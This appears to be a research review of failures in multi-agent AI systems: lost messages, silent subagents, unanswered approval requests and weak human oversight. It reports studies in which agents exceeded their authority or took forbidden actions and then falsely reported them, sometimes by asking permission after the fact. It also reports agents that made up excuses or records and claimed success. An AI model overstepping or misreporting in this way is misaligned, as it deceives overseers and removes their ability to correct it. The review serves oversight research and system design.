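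Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff, so the overall figures overstate the flat layout's advantage. A company whose link mostly loses requests would gain much less from a second route.

Information can also be recovered by looking again. The administration tasks show this, here with DeepSeek's success rates when a message was lost:

| Layout | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handoff lost |
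|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker reads pages repeatedly, so it often gets another chance to see what it missed. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost an observation, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. The worker had stopped reading pages by the time of the evidence handoff, so evidence lost there could not be recovered unless it had a second route. In the forum, software and office tasks, the agents never went back for what they had missed, and no run in the matched comparison succeeded after losing a request or observation.

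Switching to the flat layout recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for switching the model. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, which might be better at noticing a gap and asking about it. But even a much better model needs a way to get the missing evidence.

A second route helps only if it doesn't fail along with the first. If each route loses 10% of messages, both fail together 1% of the time when the losses are independent, but about 5.3% of the time when half of each route's losses come from a server they share. In the migration, the copying agent could send its record counts to the checking agent and also write them in the status table, but the second copy adds little if both routes depend on the same failing network.

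Agents need more routes if some peers may be wrong. Lee and colleagues have each agent score its neighbours' answers and discard up to *F* of the worst, where *F* is the largest number of faulty neighbours it might have. Each agent therefore needs more than *F* neighbours, or it could discard every answer it receives. The network also needs enough links that discarding answers can't split it into isolated groups.

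The second route in Zhou and colleagues' study barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. The flat layout removed so many obvious failures that about half of the remaining failures were silent.

### Resending a message and checking its contents

Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

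Resending recovered 67.9% of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, and checking recovered the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated, but hardly helped when evidence was bad. Checking raised success from 55.6% to 100% when evidence was incomplete. On the forum tasks, checking raised success only to 77.8%, but the agents did no better without faults.

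Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy avoids the fault. The combined protection rescued all 18 sequential runs when the researchers corrupted only the first handoff, but none when they also corrupted the replacement. Forwarding a corrupted message again just repeats the fault, so the agent needs a fresh reading from the source, such as a new count of the records in the database.

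Checking only the final result can miss these problems. In one set of flat runs with faults, every run succeeded, yet in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

### Working channels, used badly

Agents can also fail when every message arrives. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 multi-round debates that ended with a wrong answer. In these debates, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own.

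The failed debates differed from successful ones in what the agents did after making mistakes. The agents failed to correct an error in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, and 91.2% of 500 successful debates contained at least one error of some kind.

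Many of these problems began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. About a third of groups that started with a wrong majority recovered, and about nine in ten that started with a correct majority kept it. When only a minority started with the correct answer, the group was more than twice as likely to suppress that answer as to adopt it.

Access to evidence made the largest difference here too. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting the agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Teams whose agents all used the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more trouble correcting errors, perhaps because their members shared blind spots.

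Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, several of them small. A language model did most of the labelling, although its labels agreed well with people's. The study's question-and-answer debates differ from long jobs in which agents change files and databases. The results still support having the migration agents check each other's reports when they reconnect.

### A subagent that doesn't report back

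In many products, a main agent gives parts of a job to subagents and combines what they return. Subagents commonly fail to return anything. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) recorded 9,016 tasks that a main agent running on GPT-5 sent to subagents while answering difficult research questions on the live web. About 13% returned nothing before the main agent gave its final answer. In 634 of the tasks, the subagent stopped with an error, usually because of a fault at an outside service, and in 498 it was still working.

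If a job used ten subagents, each with an independent 13% chance of returning nothing, all ten would report back only about a quarter of the time. The main agent therefore needs a rule for incomplete results. Answering while 498 subagent tasks were still running wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the main agent may already have had enough evidence. It matters more whether the agent disclosed what was missing, and these counts don't show that.

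A subagent can also return an answer without reporting that something failed. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared a single agent searching the web with a main agent that delegated the searching. On questions where a website refused access, the single agent answered about 73% correctly. The main agent answered 54% correctly when it had to delegate and 52% when delegation was optional. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, whereas a main agent sees only the subagent's final reply. The affected questions may have been harder in some groups than in others, so delegation may not explain the whole difference. A company can still reduce the risk with little effort by requiring every subagent to list any sources it couldn't reach.

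*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) simulates missing peers directly. In its missions, a main agent coordinates four subagents, and any component may crash, stall for 30 seconds, return corrupted content or fall silent for 150 seconds. The main agent can retry a job with the same subagent. A mission succeeds if the main agent delivers four correct numbers, so this too mainly tests whether the job gets done.

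### Coordinating with no messages

When agents can't exchange messages, copies of one model may have an advantage. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose an option and score well only if they match, although each would prefer to match on a different one. If both choose at random with the probabilities that standard game theory suggests, they average 1.2 points each. Two copies of a language model both chose option A and scored 3 and 2. Sinishaw's tests rotate the labels so that a habit of picking the first option isn't mistaken for coordination.

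That habit of agreeing may not carry over to groups that include people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people and warns that the two may fail to coordinate if different options stand out to each. One-off games are also much simpler than a night's work, so a rule agreed in advance is still safer.

### When the approver doesn't answer

Most of these experiments test task success rather than conduct, such as whether the agent stayed within its authority and reported honestly. An agent that guesses the engineer's answer and happens to be right can succeed at the task even though it would fail a test of conduct.

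Few studies directly test what agents do during silence by leaving a request unanswered and counting how often the agent waits, asks again, guesses, acts or invents a reply. There seem to be no published rates covering all of these responses. *AgentHabit* (2026) has categories that would suit such a test, separating agents that ask and wait from those that ask while proceeding, proceed on stated assumptions, proceed on unstated ones, or leave out the affected work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person takes to respond to a handoff and what the agent does during the delay.

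Neither *AgentAbstain* (2026) nor *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives credit to an agent that acts first and raises the matter afterwards. *AgentAbstain* also doesn't count a system error as a decision to hold back. In an outage, an agent that stops only because its connection crashed hasn't shown that it would have waited.

The closest evidence comes from tests in which a user is available to answer. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, which has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases and scores task completion and overstepping separately. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they asked the user first. It also found that models ask less often when acting than their own judgements of similar cases suggest they should.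 A company therefore can't rely on what its agents say they would do when nobody is available.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy that allows or forbids an action. They then compared what the agent did with what it reported. The rates below are for agents that had already read the fact forbidding the action:

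| Model | Took the forbidden action | False reports after doing so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% | About 0.7% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% | About 0.4% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% | About 2% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% | About 0.9% |

Gemma-4 overstepped most often but usually admitted it. Muse overstepped much less often but was the most likely to both overstep and misreport it. An engineer returning after a night without contact needs to know how often an agent oversteps and how often it misreports doing so, and a count of violations measures only the first.

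Some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet taken it. If the approver refused, the agent could falsely report that it had been unable to proceed. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of the reports were false when the agent had asked afterwards, compared with 8% otherwise. Part of that gap comes from Muse, which often asked afterwards and misreported about 70% of its violations whether or not it had asked. The pattern also held in Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, where asking afterwards was rare.

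This pattern would be especially hard to spot if the approver were silent, because the engineer would wake to a request for an action the agent had already taken. A log that the agent can't edit would show the order of events. Fayyazi and colleagues also tried reading the model's internal activity just before each action and having the surrounding software ask an approver if repeated warnings appeared. This method still needs an approver who answers, but in Gemma-4 it cut violations from 70% to 9% at points where they were likely, without blocking authorised work.

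A stop instruction can sometimes reach agents by a route other than the broken link. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) placed a notice on a server telling AI agents to stay out. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code withdrew every time they saw it. When their instructions also claimed that the owner had authorised the work, GPT-4o withdrew only 20% of the time, while the other two still always withdrew. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the method could be useful. If the engineer can reach the database but not the agents, a notice in the status table might stop them, as long as the company has tested that its agents obey it.

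The evidence that agents invent answers consists mostly of individual cases:

- In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), an agent asks a colleague for approval to delete several code repositories. The colleague asks an unexpected question, and the agent makes up an estimate of "1-2 weeks".
- In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), the researchers told banking agents only that some data was loading. Under pressure from a customer, one blamed a delay between two systems that it had invented.
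- In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), an agent failed to download a medical record, made one up and reported success.

These cases show what can happen but not how often. The banking case is the closest to lost contact. An agent makes the same mistake if it reports that "the approval service is down" when it knows only that nobody has replied, and an engineer may then waste time repairing a service that works.

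### What products do with an unanswered request

The software around a model often determines what happens before the model can act. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) examined this software, which runs the model's commands and asks people for approval. Four of the five programs tested on this point wait for approval with no time limit. With this approach, a missing reply is never treated as approval, but a task such as a database migration can be left half-finished overnight.

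Joshi recommends that the software record, for each piece of work, whether anyone is there to answer. If nobody is, it should immediately refuse any action that needs approval and tell the model why, so the agent can start its fallback. The wording matters because an agent that mistakes the message for a person's refusal might abandon a plan that the engineer would have approved. Joshi describes a program that cancelled an open request as it shut down, which looked like a person's refusal.

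Anthropic's documentation for building agents on Claude Code distinguishes requests for approval to use a tool from questions to the user. For questions, Claude Code has a timer that accepts whichever option is already selected when time runs out, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. Classmethod says the default is to wait forever, but a user complains in *make claude code wait for your answer again* that the program had begun choosing after 60 seconds, so the default has probably varied between versions.

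A timer is reasonable for a question such as which colour to use in a chart. But answering "Which database should I retire?" also approves retiring one. Companies should therefore decide which questions may time out based on what the answer would allow the agent to do.

Timers can also leave the user and the agent with different beliefs about whether a question is still open. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state*, a bug report from a user of the programming tool Cursor, describes a question that expired while the user was typing. The form stayed on the screen, but the agent ignored anything submitted through it. This is only one report, but the fault is the same as when an approval gets lost on its way to the agent.

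Even an answer that arrives may not have the right effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) checked what happened after people approved or rejected an agent's action. Two widely used agent toolkits sometimes lost approved work: CrewAI when restoring a paused job, and Google's ADK when handling several confirmations at once. Four publicly shared workflows for the automation tool n8n carried out the protected action after someone pressed "Reject". A company should test both approval and rejection, and check the database afterwards as well as the message on the screen.

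A refusal may also cover less than the person intended. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit.

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that began choosing its own tasks once the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Its policy allowed inspection, reports, building tools and reversible local maintenance, but not payments, publishing or destructive changes. These limits make such autonomy much safer, but someone still has to check that each "reversible" step can be undone.

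### Overseers who answer but miss the problem

Getting a reply doesn't guarantee useful oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In some tasks, the faulty code still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that passing didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of these 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

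Participants who found the fault averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. A recent visible failure may also have made participants more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that the extra care wears off quickly.

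Better requests can help people reject unsafe actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, 39 when they also saw a log of earlier events, and 29 when the prompt explained the consequences. The drop from 39 to 29 could be due to chance, so most of the benefit may come from showing what has already happened. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

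Many users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed every action in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, but they show that a setting meant to save time can remove the last check on an agent's actions.

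Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem gets worse over time, because people who rely on agents fall out of practice in the skills they need to oversee them. Much of their evidence comes from research on other kinds of automation. They suggest rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them maintain their skills as part of their work. For the migration, that would mean having the engineer occasionally do a rollback by hand, so that they still know how if they are called at 3 a.m.
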